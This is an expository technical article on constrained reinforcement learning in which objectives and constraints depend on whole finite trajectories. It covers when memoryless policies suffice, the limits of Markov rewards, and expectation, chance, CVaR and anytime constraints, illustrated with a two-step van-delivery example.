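# Constrained reinforcement learning with objectives and constraints on whole finite trajectories

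## Background: trajectories, policies and constraints

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program, or agent, to score well on one measure while keeping other measures within limits. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent acts, observes what follows, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more. Designers often struggle to express everything they care about in that single number. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) gave the example of an industrial robot arm learning to assemble a new product, which could damage itself, the plant or the people working nearby while it is still learning. They left the reward unchanged and put explicit limits on the harms.

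Most theory of constrained reinforcement learning assumes that rewards and harms arrive at each step and add up. But many constraints people want to impose depend on the whole trajectory, such as whether a robot inspected a valve before opening it, or whether a vehicle's wear exceeded its allowance at any point in the day. Handling these harder cases requires some standard concepts.

### The decision process

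A Markov decision process (MDP) models sequential decisions under uncertainty. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a distribution $\mu$ over starting states, and transition probabilities $p_t(s' \mid s, a)$, which give the chance that the next state is $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$. The process is called "Markov" because, given the current state and action, the next state does not depend on earlier states and actions.

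In the finite-horizon version, the process stops after a fixed number of steps, $H$. Guin and Bhatnagar (2022), in *A Policy Gradient Approach for Finite Horizon Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, mention an investor who must repeatedly decide how to divide money in the stock market over a limited period. The decision depends on how much time remains, so a rule that works well on the first day may work poorly on the last. Much of the literature instead uses an infinite horizon, where a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 shrinks each later reward and keeps the total finite.

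One complete run of the process is a trajectory,

$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H).$$

Where rewards or costs are themselves random, the record of the run includes the observed values as well.

### Policies, with and without memory

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. By step $t$ the agent has seen the history $h_t = (s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_t)$. A history-dependent policy may use all of this history to assign probabilities $\pi_t(a \mid h_t)$ to the available actions. A memoryless policy uses only the current state and the step number, with probabilities $\pi_t(a \mid s_t)$. Most authors call memoryless policies "Markov" or "Markovian"; *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) gives "history-independent" as a synonym. A memoryless policy is stationary if it also ignores the step number and applies the same rule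 at every step. Any of these policies may be deterministic or randomised.

A policy and a process together fix the probability of every trajectory:

$$P^\pi(\tau) = \mu(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{H-1} \pi_t(a_t \mid h_t)\, p_t(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

From left to right, the factors in the product are the probabilities of the starting state drawn by the environment, the action drawn by the agent, the next state drawn by the environment, and so on to the end of the trajectory. The designer controls only the $\pi$ factors. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the same product for memoryless policies, with $s_t$ in place of $h_t$.

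### The standard constrained problem

The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds costs to this picture. At each step the agent earns a reward $r_t(s_t, a_t)$ and incurs one or more costs $c^{(i)}_t(s_t, a_t)$, and each cost has a limit $d_i$. The problem is

$$\max_\pi \; E^\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(s_t, a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E^\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} c^{(i)}_t(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d_i, \quad i = 1, \ldots, M.$$

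Here $E^\pi$ is the average over trajectories drawn from $P^\pi$. A policy is feasible if it meets all $M$ limits. Guin and Bhatnagar also allow a final reward and final costs that depend on the last state, which changes nothing essential.

The standard reference is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which built on existing work. *Approximate Solutions To Constrained Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (2022) lists a linear-programming method for this finite-horizon, total-cost problem among the field's earliest developments. Researchers later applied reinforcement learning to the model for cases where the transition probabilities are unknown or the state space is too large for a linear program.

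### Why memory adds nothing in the standard problem

In a CMDP, some memoryless policy is always among the best, so an agent gains nothing by remembering its history. Altman has a section on "the dominance of Markov policies", and *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) attributes the result to one of his theorems. The finite-horizon argument is short, and the rest of the subject depends on where it fails.

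Take any history-dependent policy $\pi$, and let $q_t(s, a)$ be the probability that at step $t$ the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. The expected total cost is then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{s,a} q_t(s, a)\, c_t(s, a),$$

and the expected total reward has the same form. Nothing else about $\pi$ enters. Now build a memoryless policy $\bar\pi$ that, in state $s$ at step $t$, chooses each action as often as $\pi$ does on average over all the histories that lead there:

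$$\bar\pi_t(a \mid s) = \frac{q_t(s, a)}{\sum_{a'} q_t(s, a')}.$$

In states that $\pi$ never reaches at that step, $\bar\pi$ may choose actions in any way. Both policies start from the same distribution of states. If their state distributions agree at step $t$, their joint distributions of state and action also agree at step $t$, by construction. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state distributions agree at step $t+1$ and, by induction, at every step up to $H$. The two policies therefore have the same expected reward and the same expected costs, so $\bar\pi$ is feasible if $\pi$ is.

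The argument requires the scores to be sums of per-step terms, because otherwise the $q_t$ would not determine them. It also requires Markov dynamics, without which equal distributions at one step would not carry over to the next.

In an unconstrained discounted problem, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal whatever the starting state, as *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* notes. With a constraint, the agent may have to randomise. Suppose a single decision offers either 10 units of reward at a cost of 1 or nothing at no cost, and the expected cost may not exceed one half. The only feasible deterministic choice earns nothing, while a coin flip between the two options earns 5 on average. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that if a discounted problem with $M$ constraints has a feasible policy, it has an optimal stationary policy that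 uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic policy would.

Constraints can also break Bellman's principle of optimality, on which dynamic programming relies. Under this principle, the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever point the agent has reached. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that constraints on expected frequencies of states and actions can produce a unique optimal policy that violates the principle, and that constraints on individual sample paths avoid this problem. A limit on an expected value applies to the average over all possible runs, so the best action in one run can depend on what the agent would have done in another.

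### From sums to whole runs

Liu and colleagues also point out that a limit on expected cost permits visits to very costly states if they are rare enough. Moghimi and Ávila Pires saw this effect in a simulated driving task, where an agent trained under such a limit kept its mean cost slightly below the budget. Its individual runs often exceeded the budget, sometimes reaching more than twice that amount.

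One way to respond is to keep the totals but score them differently. In 2006 Yoshinobu Kadota, Masami Kurano and Masami Yasuda published *Discounted Markov decision processes with utility constraints*, which extended the constrained model in this direction. They had earlier studied the unconstrained case, in *Discounted Markov Decision Processes with General Utility Functions*. Write $R$ for the vector of total rewards and costs in a run. In the notation of Moghimi and Ávila Pires, the 2006 problem is

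$$\max_\pi \; E^\pi[f(R)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E^\pi[g(R)] \le 0,$$

where $f$ and $g$ are utilities, functions that say how much a given total is worth or how much it hurts. If $g$ charges only for cost above a budget, for instance, a run that finishes well under budget can no longer offset one that finishes far over.

*Regret-optimal policies in absorbing semi-Markov decision processes with multiple constraints*, a companion paper by the same three authors, gives a reason to consider several utilities at once. Members of a group may value the same outcome differently, so the group maximises one member's utility while keeping the others' above agreed minimums. For processes where the time between steps is random, the paper proves that an optimal policy exists whenever some policy strictly satisfies every constraint. The optimal policy's actions depend on the current state, the time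 elapsed and the reward earned so far.

That dependence on running totals comes from the curved utility. Moghimi and Ávila Pires report that, even without constraints, memoryless policies are enough only for a small class of utilities, the identity and the exponential functions. They are enough for the exponential because $e^{x+y} = e^x e^y$, so the amount the agent has already collected multiplies the value of every option by the same factor without changing their ranking. For most other utilities, the amount already collected changes which option is best, and the given state does not contain that amount.

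A utility of the total is still a fairly tame function of a run, since it ignores the order of events. The general problem drops this restriction as well:

$$\max_\pi \; E^\pi[F(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to a condition on } G(\tau),$$

where $F$ and $G$ are any real-valued functions of an $H$-step trajectory. The condition may concern the average of $G$, the probability that $G$ exceeds a limit, or every run that can occur. Liu and colleagues state a version with a limit on the average, and note that a Transformer, a neural network that reads a whole sequence, could supply a trajectory cost that does not split into step-wise costs. The standard CMDP is the special case in which $F$ and $G$ are sums over steps and the condition is on an average.

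With finitely many states and actions there are finitely many trajectories, so $E^\pi[F(\tau)]$ is the finite sum $\sum_\tau P^\pi(\tau) F(\tau)$. This sum is hard to compute directly because it can have so many terms. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, a memoryless policy is a table of 800 probabilities, but there are $10^{21} \times 4^{20}$, or about $10^{33}$, conceivable trajectories.

The reduction to memoryless policies now fails, as a small example shows. An agent in a single-state environment chooses left or right twice. It scores 1 if the two choices match and 0 otherwise, and it must go left exactly once on average. An agent with memory can flip a coin for the first choice and repeat the result, which meets the constraint and scores 1 every time. A memoryless agent that goes left with probability $p$ at the first step must go left with probability $1-p$ at the second to meet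 the constraint. Its choices match with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half. At $p = \tfrac12$ the two agents have the same probability of going left at each step, so any sum of per-step terms has the same expected value for both.

### Non-Markovian scores and non-Markovian worlds

The left-right example has Markov dynamics, which is easy to overlook because people call a problem "non-Markovian" both when its score depends on the past and when its transitions do. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2026) separates the two in its definitions. The agent's action may depend on the entire history, while the next state, given that history, depends only on the present state and action. Kadota and colleagues make the same assumption about transitions in their companion paper, although they put no special condition on how utility depends on the totals.

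Non-Markovian dynamics are a different problem from non-Markovian scores. Suppose a van's brakes fade with use and the state omits their temperature. The chance of a skid then depends on how the driver has braked over the past hour, so the product formula for $P^\pi(\tau)$ is wrong as written, and even maximizing a plain sum of rewards may require a policy with memory. If only the score is non-Markovian, the product formula still holds, and a simulator given only the current state can generate every run correctly. Only scoring the finished run requires its history. The usual solution in both cases is state augmentation, which adds a summary of the past to the state. For the van, the summary must include what is needed to predict what happens next, while for the score it must record what the run has earned or used up so far.

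### A two-step delivery

A small example illustrates the rest of the subject. A van driver makes a delivery in two steps and chooses "fast" or "slow" at each one. Fast earns 3 and causes wear of 0 or 2 with equal probability, independently at each step. Slow earns 1 and causes no wear. Total wear is limited to 2.

| Actions | Total reward | Chance of total wear 0 | Chance of total wear 2 | Chance of total wear 4 |
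|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast, fast | 6 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| fast, slow (either order) | 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| slow, slow | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The given state contains only the step number. A gauge shows the wear after each step, and the history includes the reading. A memoryless policy therefore consists of two numbers, the probabilities of going fast at the first and second steps. A history-dependent policy needs four, one for the first step and three for the second, because the driver may have gone fast without wear, fast with wear, or slow.

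The dynamics are Markov, since the wear at the second step does not depend on the wear at the first. Total wear is the sum of the wear at each step, so a limit on its average fits the standard CMDP. Total wear exceeds 2 only when both steps cause wear, and no per-step charges can sum to 1 in those runs and 0 in all others. Let $x(w)$ and $y(w)$ be the charges for wear $w$ at the first and second steps when the driver goes fast twice. Runs within the limit must have a total charge of 0, so $x(0)+y(0)$, $x(2)+y(0)$ and $x(0)+y(2)$ are all zero. Adding the last two and subtracting the first gives $x(2)+y(2)=0$, but the total charge for this violation should be 1.

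## What functions of a whole trajectory can express

The argument about the van's wear limit works as a general test. Suppose we cut two runs after the same step and exchange their endings. If the score is a sum of per-step terms, the exchange only moves terms from one run to the other, so the combined score stays the same. If even one such exchange changes the combined score of a trajectory function, that function cannot be a sum of per-step terms on the given state, even with terms that differ from step to step.

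### Five families of trajectory functions

Utilities of the total, introduced in the background section, have the form $F(\tau) = f\left(\sum_t r_t(s_t, a_t)\right)$. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, mention the goal of keeping a total within a range. Suppose a battery starts the day at 20% and must finish between 40% and 60%, so $f$ is 1 if the final charge is in that range and 0 otherwise. A run that adds 30 points in the morning and 30 in the afternoon finishes at 80%, and a run that adds nothing stays at 20%, so both fail. If the two runs swap afternoons, both finish at 50% and succeed.

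In a coverage function, a second visit adds less than the first. Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023), in *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, describe a drone that surveys a forest for gorilla nests and learns little from flying over the same area again. The mathematical property is submodularity. For any sets of visited places $A \subseteq B$ and any place $v$ outside $B$,

$$F(A \cup \{v\}) - F(A) \ge F(B \cup \{v\}) - F(B),$$

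so a new place is worth at least as much early in the survey as it is later. In another of their examples, an agent collects items from several groups and scores

$$F(\tau) = \sum_i \min(|\tau \cap g_i|, d_i),$$

where $|\tau \cap g_i|$ is the number of items it picks up from group $i$ and $d_i$ is the number worth having. If one apple and one pear are enough, a run that collects two apples scores 1, as does a run that collects two pears. After an exchange, each run has one of each and scores 2.

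Coverage problems are hard even when remembering the past doesn't help. Prajapat and colleagues prove that if the environment is deterministic and the starting state is fixed, the best memoryless policy does as well as the best history-dependent one, because the agent can plan its whole route in advance and follow it by step number. Even in these environments, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best possible score on every problem.

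Ordering rules are the natural subject of temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. On finite traces, $\mathsf{G}\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds from now until the end of the run, and $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ means that $\psi$ happens at some point and $\varphi$ holds until then. The rule "visit A before B, and never visit C after B" becomes

$$(\neg B \;\mathsf{U}\; A) \,\wedge\, \mathsf{G}(B \rightarrow \mathsf{G}\,\neg C),$$

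and $F(\tau)$ is 1 if the run satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not. The run A, C, B passes and the run A, B, C fails. Exchanging their last visits gives A, C, C and A, B, B, which both pass.

Designers can also assign different rewards to different sequences of events. In a mining task from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), an agent that reaches the marketplace earns 1 if it has collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum. It earns nothing if it breaks the prescribed order or steps on a trap. The agent's position in the marketplace does not determine which reward it earns.

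Signal temporal logic extends these rules to measured quantities and time limits. It also has a numerical score, robustness, which measures how comfortably a run passes or how badly it fails. For a requirement $h(x) \le d$ on a single reading $x$, the robustness is $d - h(x)$. Over a window of steps from $a$ to $b$,

$$\rho(\mathsf{G}_{[a,b]}\varphi) = \min_{a \le k \le b} \rho_k(\varphi), \qquad \rho(\mathsf{F}_{[a,b]}\varphi) = \max_{a \le k \le b} \rho_k(\varphi),$$

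where $\rho_k(\varphi)$ is the robustness of $\varphi$ at step $k$. The minimum applies when $\varphi$ must hold throughout the window, and the maximum when it must hold at least once. If two requirements must both hold, the robustness is the smaller of their scores.

Ikemoto and Ushio (2022), in *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation*, give an example in which every window of four readings must include a visit to each of two zones, one from −2.5 to 0 and the other from 0 to 2.5. If the latest readings are −0.5, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, the first lies 0.5 inside the lower zone and the third lies 1.0 inside the upper zone. The robustness of the window is the smaller of these, 0.5. Only the oldest reading is in the lower zone, and it is about to drop out of the window, so the system must move down at once. With readings of −1.5, −2.5, −0.5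 and 1.5, the robustness is 1.0 and the system does not need to move down immediately. The current reading is 1.5 in both cases, but the right action differs. Ikemoto and Ushio use such formulas as constraints while the agent optimises something else, such as fuel.

Nobody can write a formula for some requirements, such as driving considerately. If people can recognise considerate driving, a designer can collect their verdicts on recorded runs and train a classifier on them. The trajectory function is then $F(\tau) = C_\theta(\tau)$, the classifier's estimate of the probability that a judge would approve the run. This function can depend on any pattern in the run that the classifier can detect.

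### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Even when a score fails the exchange test, a reward given at each step might produce the same behaviour, which is usually what designers care about. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked when such a reward exists. A Markov reward here depends only on the current state, the action and possibly the next state.

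Abel and colleagues consider three ways to define a task. First, a designer may name a set of acceptable policies, and the reward must make all of them optimal and every other policy worse. Second, a designer may rank policies, at least partially, and require their expected total rewards to follow the ranking. Third, a designer may rank trajectories of a fixed length, for instance by treating reaching a goal safely within thirty steps as equally good as reaching a subgoal within twenty. In the first two cases, the policies are deterministic and memoryless. For each kind of task, they prove that some combination of task and environment has no suitable Markov reward.

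One of their examples is a grid world where the agent must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The one-state, two-step problem from the background section is a miniature version, in which the acceptable policies are LL (left twice) and RR (right twice). Let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the rewards at the two steps. The totals are

$$V(LL) = r_0(L) + r_1(L), \qquad V(RR) = r_0(R) + r_1(R),$$
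$$V(LR) = r_0(L) + r_1(R), \qquad V(RL) = r_0(R) + r_1(L).$$

The sums $V(LL) + V(RR)$ and $V(LR) + V(RL)$ are equal because they contain the same four rewards. If LL and RR both achieve the maximum $V^*$, then LR and RL must total $2V^*$. Neither can exceed $V^*$, so both must equal it. Any Markov reward that makes LL and RR optimal therefore makes all four policies optimal.

Abel and colleagues describe a similar case with two states and two actions, where the agent must choose a different action in each state. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes it optimal to repeat the same action. They also consider a looser standard, under which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. This helps with some tasks. For example, if the only unacceptable policy in the two-state problem chooses the second action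 in both states, it is enough to give that action a lower reward in both. The looser standard does not help with the same-direction task, because LL and RR cannot both have higher values than LR and RL when the two pairs have equal totals.

The same paper contains a polynomial-time test for whether a reward exists. A policy's expected total reward is

$$V^\pi = \sum_{s,a} \rho^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a),$$

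where $\rho^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, discounted if necessary. These visit counts depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward. Once they are known, "this policy must beat that one" is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and a linear program can look for rewards that satisfy all the inequalities by the widest possible margin. If the widest margin is positive, the program returns a reward function. If it is zero, none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm avoids listing every other policy by comparing the acceptable ones only with their "fringe", the policies that differ from one of them in a single action. In the two-step problem the margin is zero because LL and RR together use each action once at each step, exactly as LR and RL do.

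Abel and colleagues ran the test on random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues conclude that inexpressible tasks also occur outside contrived cases. But random sets of policies poorly represent what people want from machines, so the experiment does not show how often the problem arises in practice.

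### Trade-offs, risk and abilities

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, examined whether Markov rewards can express three classes of task with obvious practical uses. They required a reward to rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters. If the reward only had to make the right policy optimal, the question would be almost trivial, because any single deterministic stationary policy is optimal for some Markov reward. For example, the reward could give 1 only when the agent takes the action that policy would take, but the designer would have to know the policy already to write that reward.

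Their analysis starts with tasks that have several objectives. If one Markov reward reproduces the designer's ranking, then a weighted sum of the original rewards also does. A single Markov reward therefore cannot express maximising the worst of several scores, or strict priorities, where a lower objective only breaks ties in a higher one. It also cannot express a constrained objective that requires one expected total to reach a threshold and then maximises another. The exceptions are degenerate cases, such as a threshold that every policy meets.

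A cautious designer may prefer a guaranteed total reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. In a single decision, a concave utility captures this preference. For whole trajectories, Skalse and Abate show that a designer cannot build such a utility of the total into a second Markov reward. If two Markov rewards rank all infinite trajectories the same way and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their discounted totals differ only by rescaling and shifting. Even exponential utility fails, although memoryless policies are enough to optimise it. The theorem considers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, but in a tree-shaped environment, where no two histories lead to the same state, a designer can transform the total in any way, because the state already records the past.

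Skalse and Abate call their remaining class "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. For example, the task "always be able to return to the start" requires that the agent never enter a state from which it cannot return, whether or not it actually returns. For any one environment, an ordinary reward can express this task by penalising the states with no way back. Except in trivial cases, no single reward does so in all environments. Trajectory functions have the same limit. A robot might produce identical records in two buildings, even though a door locks behind the robot in only one of them. No function of the record can give the two cases different values unless the designer has already worked out which states have a way back.

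### The dispute over the reward hypothesis

These results bear on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) looked for the exact conditions under which the hypothesis is true. They started with preferences over outcomes, where an outcome is a finite history of observations and actions or a lottery over such histories. One policy is better than another if it leads to a preferred lottery at every run length beyond some point.

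Expected utility theory has four axioms for such preferences. Completeness requires that for every pair of lotteries, one is preferred or the two are equally good. Transitivity requires that if $P$ is at least as good as $Q$ and $Q$ is at least as good as $R$, then $P$ is at least as good as $R$. Independence requires that if $P$ is at least as good as $Q$, it remains so after both are mixed in the same proportion with any third lottery. Continuity requires that if $P$ is better than $Q$ and $Q$ is better than $R$, some mixture of $P$ and $R$ is as good as $Q$. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when they rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility $u$.

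A Markov reward needs a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal $\gamma$-indifference. In terms of utility, it requires that for any opening event $x$ and any lotteries $P$ and $Q$ over what follows,

$$u(x \cdot P) - u(x \cdot Q) = \gamma(x)\,[u(P) - u(Q)],$$

with $\gamma(x)$ between 0 and 1. Here $x \cdot P$ means that $x$ happens and then $P$. A shared opening may shrink the difference between two continuations, or remove it, but may never reverse their order. The five axioms hold exactly when the utility has the form $u(x \cdot h) = r(x) + \gamma(x)\,u(h)$, a discounted sum of Markov rewards in which the discount may vary from event to event.

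One of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples no longer applies in this framework. It involves two policies, one acceptable and the other not, that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can separate them, but they produce identical runs, so a designer whose preferences concern outcomes has no reason to separate them. The same-direction task is still a counterexample. The designer prefers L to R after an opening L, and R to L after an opening R. Changing the shared opening therefore reverses the preference, which the fifth axiom forbids.

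Bowling and colleagues neither affirm nor reject the hypothesis, so the disagreement is now about whether the axioms are reasonable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that the axioms exclude goals that a person cannot compare or measure on a common scale. A strict priority of safety over speed violates continuity, since no gain in speed can make up for any loss of safety, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops an axiomatic framework for decision processes with such priorities. Skalse and Abate find the axioms hard to apply in practice and offer their own theorems as a more direct guide. Abel and Ho, one of whom worked on both the 2021 and 2023 papers, now treat reward as a notation whose meaning is a preference over policies. On that view, the theorems describe the limits of one notation among several. Nobody disputes the mathematics, and a designer with a definite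 task has little need to settle the philosophical question, because the same-direction task lacks a Markov reward on the given state whether or not wanting it is rational.

### Enlarging the state

The given state is usually the designer's choice, and a larger one removes much of the difficulty. In the same-direction task, if the state includes the previous action, a reward of 1 for repeating it makes exactly LL and RR optimal. Bowling and colleagues point out that the first four axioms are enough if the reward may depend on the whole history. The designer can pay, at each step, the change in utility that the step brings about:

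$$r(x; h) = u(h \cdot x) - u(h).$$

These rewards telescope, so they add up to the utility of the finished trajectory. The construction works for any function that assigns values to unfinished trajectories as well as finished ones. Prajapat and colleagues reward their agent in the same way, for the additional coverage from each step.

If the state contains the full history, the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the run, but few problems need the full history. The ordering rule for A, B and C needs four copies of each state: one for runs that have reached neither A nor B, one for runs that have reached only A, one for runs that have reached A and then B, and one for runs that have broken the rule. A coverage problem with 20 places needs a copy for each of the $2^{20}$ sets of places the agent may have visited, which makes the state space about a million times larger.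 A window of four readings with 100 possible values each has $100^4$, or 100 million, combinations.

### What a separate constraint adds

Even with memory, a reward cannot always replace a constraint. In the earlier single-decision example, going ahead gives a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, staying put gives zero for both, and the expected cost may not exceed one half. The best feasible policy is a coin flip. If a designer replaces the limit with a penalty of $\lambda$ for going ahead, the agent always goes when $\lambda$ is below 10 and never goes when it is above 10. At exactly 10, every policy is optimal, including always going, which violates the original limit. No scalar reward makes the coin flip the only optimal policy, because an unconstrained problem of this kind always has a deterministic optimal policy.

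Bowling and colleagues trace the conflict to the axioms of independence and continuity, which constrained objectives can violate. The same decision illustrates both violations. Staying is better than going because going is infeasible. Independence requires this preference to hold when each option is mixed equally with staying. Staying mixed with staying still earns nothing, but going mixed with staying is the feasible coin flip, which earns 5, so the preference reverses. Staying ranks between the coin flip and going, so continuity requires some mixture of those two to be exactly as good as staying. No such mixture exists, because any mixture that includes going breaks the limit, and the coin flip alone is strictly better than staying.

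Constraints can also specify sets of policies that rewards cannot. Skalse and Abate report a 2022 result by Shuwa Miura on tasks that divide policies into good and bad. A constrained process expresses such a task if the good policies are feasible and the bad ones are not. A reward expresses it if the good policies are optimal and the bad ones are not. Miura proved that constrained processes can express strictly more of these tasks than rewards can.

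The same-direction task shows the difference. Suppose going left has a cost of 1 at the first step and −1 at the second, and the expected total must be at most 0. A second cost with the signs reversed has the same limit, so together the two limits force the expected total to be exactly 0. LL and RR meet both limits, LR breaks the first and RL breaks the second, so exactly the right deterministic policies are feasible, without any memory. But because the limits apply to averages, a randomised policy that flips a fresh coin at each step is also feasible. Its expected total is 0, although it changes direction in half of its runs.

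## What it means for a policy to be feasible

Whether the coin-flipping policy is feasible depends on whether the limit applies to the average over all runs, to most runs or to every run. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common formulations. In each, a policy is feasible if some number computed from it stays within a limit, but the number differs between formulations.

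### The main kinds of limit

Write $G(\tau)$ for the cost of a run and $d$ for the limit. An expectation constraint limits the average cost, a chance constraint limits the probability of exceeding $d$, and an almost-sure constraint rules out exceeding it at all:

$$E^\pi[G(\tau)] \le d, \qquad P^\pi(G(\tau) > d) \le \delta, \qquad P^\pi(G(\tau) \le d) = 1.$$

With finitely many trajectories, the almost-sure constraint means that every trajectory the policy can produce has cost at most $d$. In finance, people usually state the chance constraint in terms of value at risk, the smallest threshold that the cost exceeds with probability at most $\delta$. Tangri and Calliess (2026) note in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that the chance constraint holds exactly when the value at risk is at most $d$.

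A chance constraint counts violations but ignores their size, so a run that exceeds the limit by 1 counts the same as a run that exceeds it by 1,000. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes size into account by averaging the cost over the worst fraction $q$ of runs. With 100 recorded runs and $q = 0.1$, it is the average of the ten highest costs. The general formula also covers cases where the cut-off falls within a group of runs that cost the same:

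$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(G) = \min_\eta \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{q}\, E^\pi\big[(G(\tau) - \eta)_+\big] \right\},$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. A CVaR constraint requires this number to be at most $d$.

The expected excess, $E^\pi[(G(\tau) - d)_+]$, averages the amount by which runs exceed the limit and counts all other runs as zero. Moghimi and Ávila Pires require it to be at most zero. Since it cannot be negative, this is equivalent to requiring $G(\tau) \le d$ almost surely. No policy can satisfy the expected-excess constraint with strict inequality, which makes training harder, so they allow a small tolerance in practice.

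A chance constraint is also a limit on the expected value of an indicator, which is 1 for a run that exceeds the cost limit and 0 for any other. *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this fact to treat chance constraints together with other measures of risk. The indicator is usually non-Markovian even when the cost is an ordinary sum, as with the van's wear limit.

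### Limits that apply throughout the run

Let $G_t$ be the cost accumulated over the first $t$ steps. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, defines anytime versions of the three basic constraints by requiring each to hold for $G_t$ at every $t$:

$$E^\pi[G_t] \le d, \qquad P^\pi(G_t > d) \le \delta, \qquad P^\pi(G_t \le d) = 1 \qquad \text{for every } t.$$

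If costs are never negative, the running total never falls, so a limit on the final total also limits every earlier total, and the anytime versions add nothing. They matter when an agent can recover some of what it has used. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) gives the example of a car, for which refueling is a negative cost. Suppose a van starts with a full tank of 10 units, burns 7, takes on 5 and burns another 7. Its net use is 7, then 2, then 9, so it never runs out. If the fuel stop came after the second leg, net use would still end at 9, but it would first have to reach 14, which is more than the tank holds.

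A chance constraint can apply to each step separately, as in McMahan's definition, or to the whole run jointly:

$$P^\pi(G_t > d \text{ for some } t) \le \delta.$$

Suppose a tenth of runs exceed the limit only at step 3, and a different tenth only at step 7. The constraint at each step holds with $\delta = 0.1$, but a fifth of runs exceed the limit at some point.

Joint constraints are hard to handle directly, so a common substitute, described by Wachi and colleagues, limits the expected number of unsafe steps. The probability of at least one unsafe step is never greater than that number, so any policy that meets the substitute also meets the joint constraint with the same limit. But the substitute can be much too strict. A policy that takes 20 unsafe steps in 1% of its runs and none in the rest has an expected 0.2 unsafe steps, so it would fail a limit of 0.05 even though 99% of its runs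 are safe.

Designers can also limit the cost of each step. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy that keeps to its budget on average may still take isolated unsafe actions. Wachi and colleagues show that, if costs are never negative, an almost-sure limit on total cost is equivalent to requiring every step's cost to fit within the remaining budget. That budget depends on the run so far, so the agent must track it.

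### The delivery under each limit

In the two-step delivery, going fast earns 3 and causes wear of 0 or 2 with equal probability, while going slow earns 1 and causes no wear. Each fast step therefore adds 2 to the reward and 1 to the expected wear, compared with a slow step. Going fast at both steps has an expected wear of 2, so this policy is feasible under an expectation limit of 2. It earns 6, the most any policy can earn, but total wear reaches 4 in a quarter of runs.

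Under the almost-sure limit, wear may never exceed 2. A driver with memory can go fast first and then read the gauge. If it shows 0, another fast step is safe, because wear cannot rise above 2. If it shows 2, the driver must go slow. The average reward is

$$3 + \tfrac12 \cdot 3 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 5.$$

Starting slow and then going fast earns only 4, so 5 is the best possible. A memoryless driver goes fast with probability $p_1$ at the first step and $p_2$ at the second, so both steps cause wear with probability $p_1 p_2 / 4$. This probability must be zero, so the driver must always go slow on at least one step, and the best memoryless policy earns 4.

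If the constraint allows a 10% chance of exceeding the limit, the driver with memory can go fast first, then go fast again if there was no wear and with probability $z$ if there was. Wear exceeds 2 only if the first step causes wear, the driver goes fast anyway and the second step causes wear too, which has probability $\tfrac12 \cdot z \cdot \tfrac12 = z/4$. The constraint therefore allows $z$ up to $0.4$. In the half of runs where the first step causes wear, the driver earns 2 more with probability $z$, so the expected reward is $5 + z$, which is $5.4$ at $z = 0.4$. Starting slow in some runs does not help, because if the driver starts fast with probability $p$, the expected reward is at most $4 + p + pz$ with $pz \le 0.4$, which is greatest at $p = 1$.

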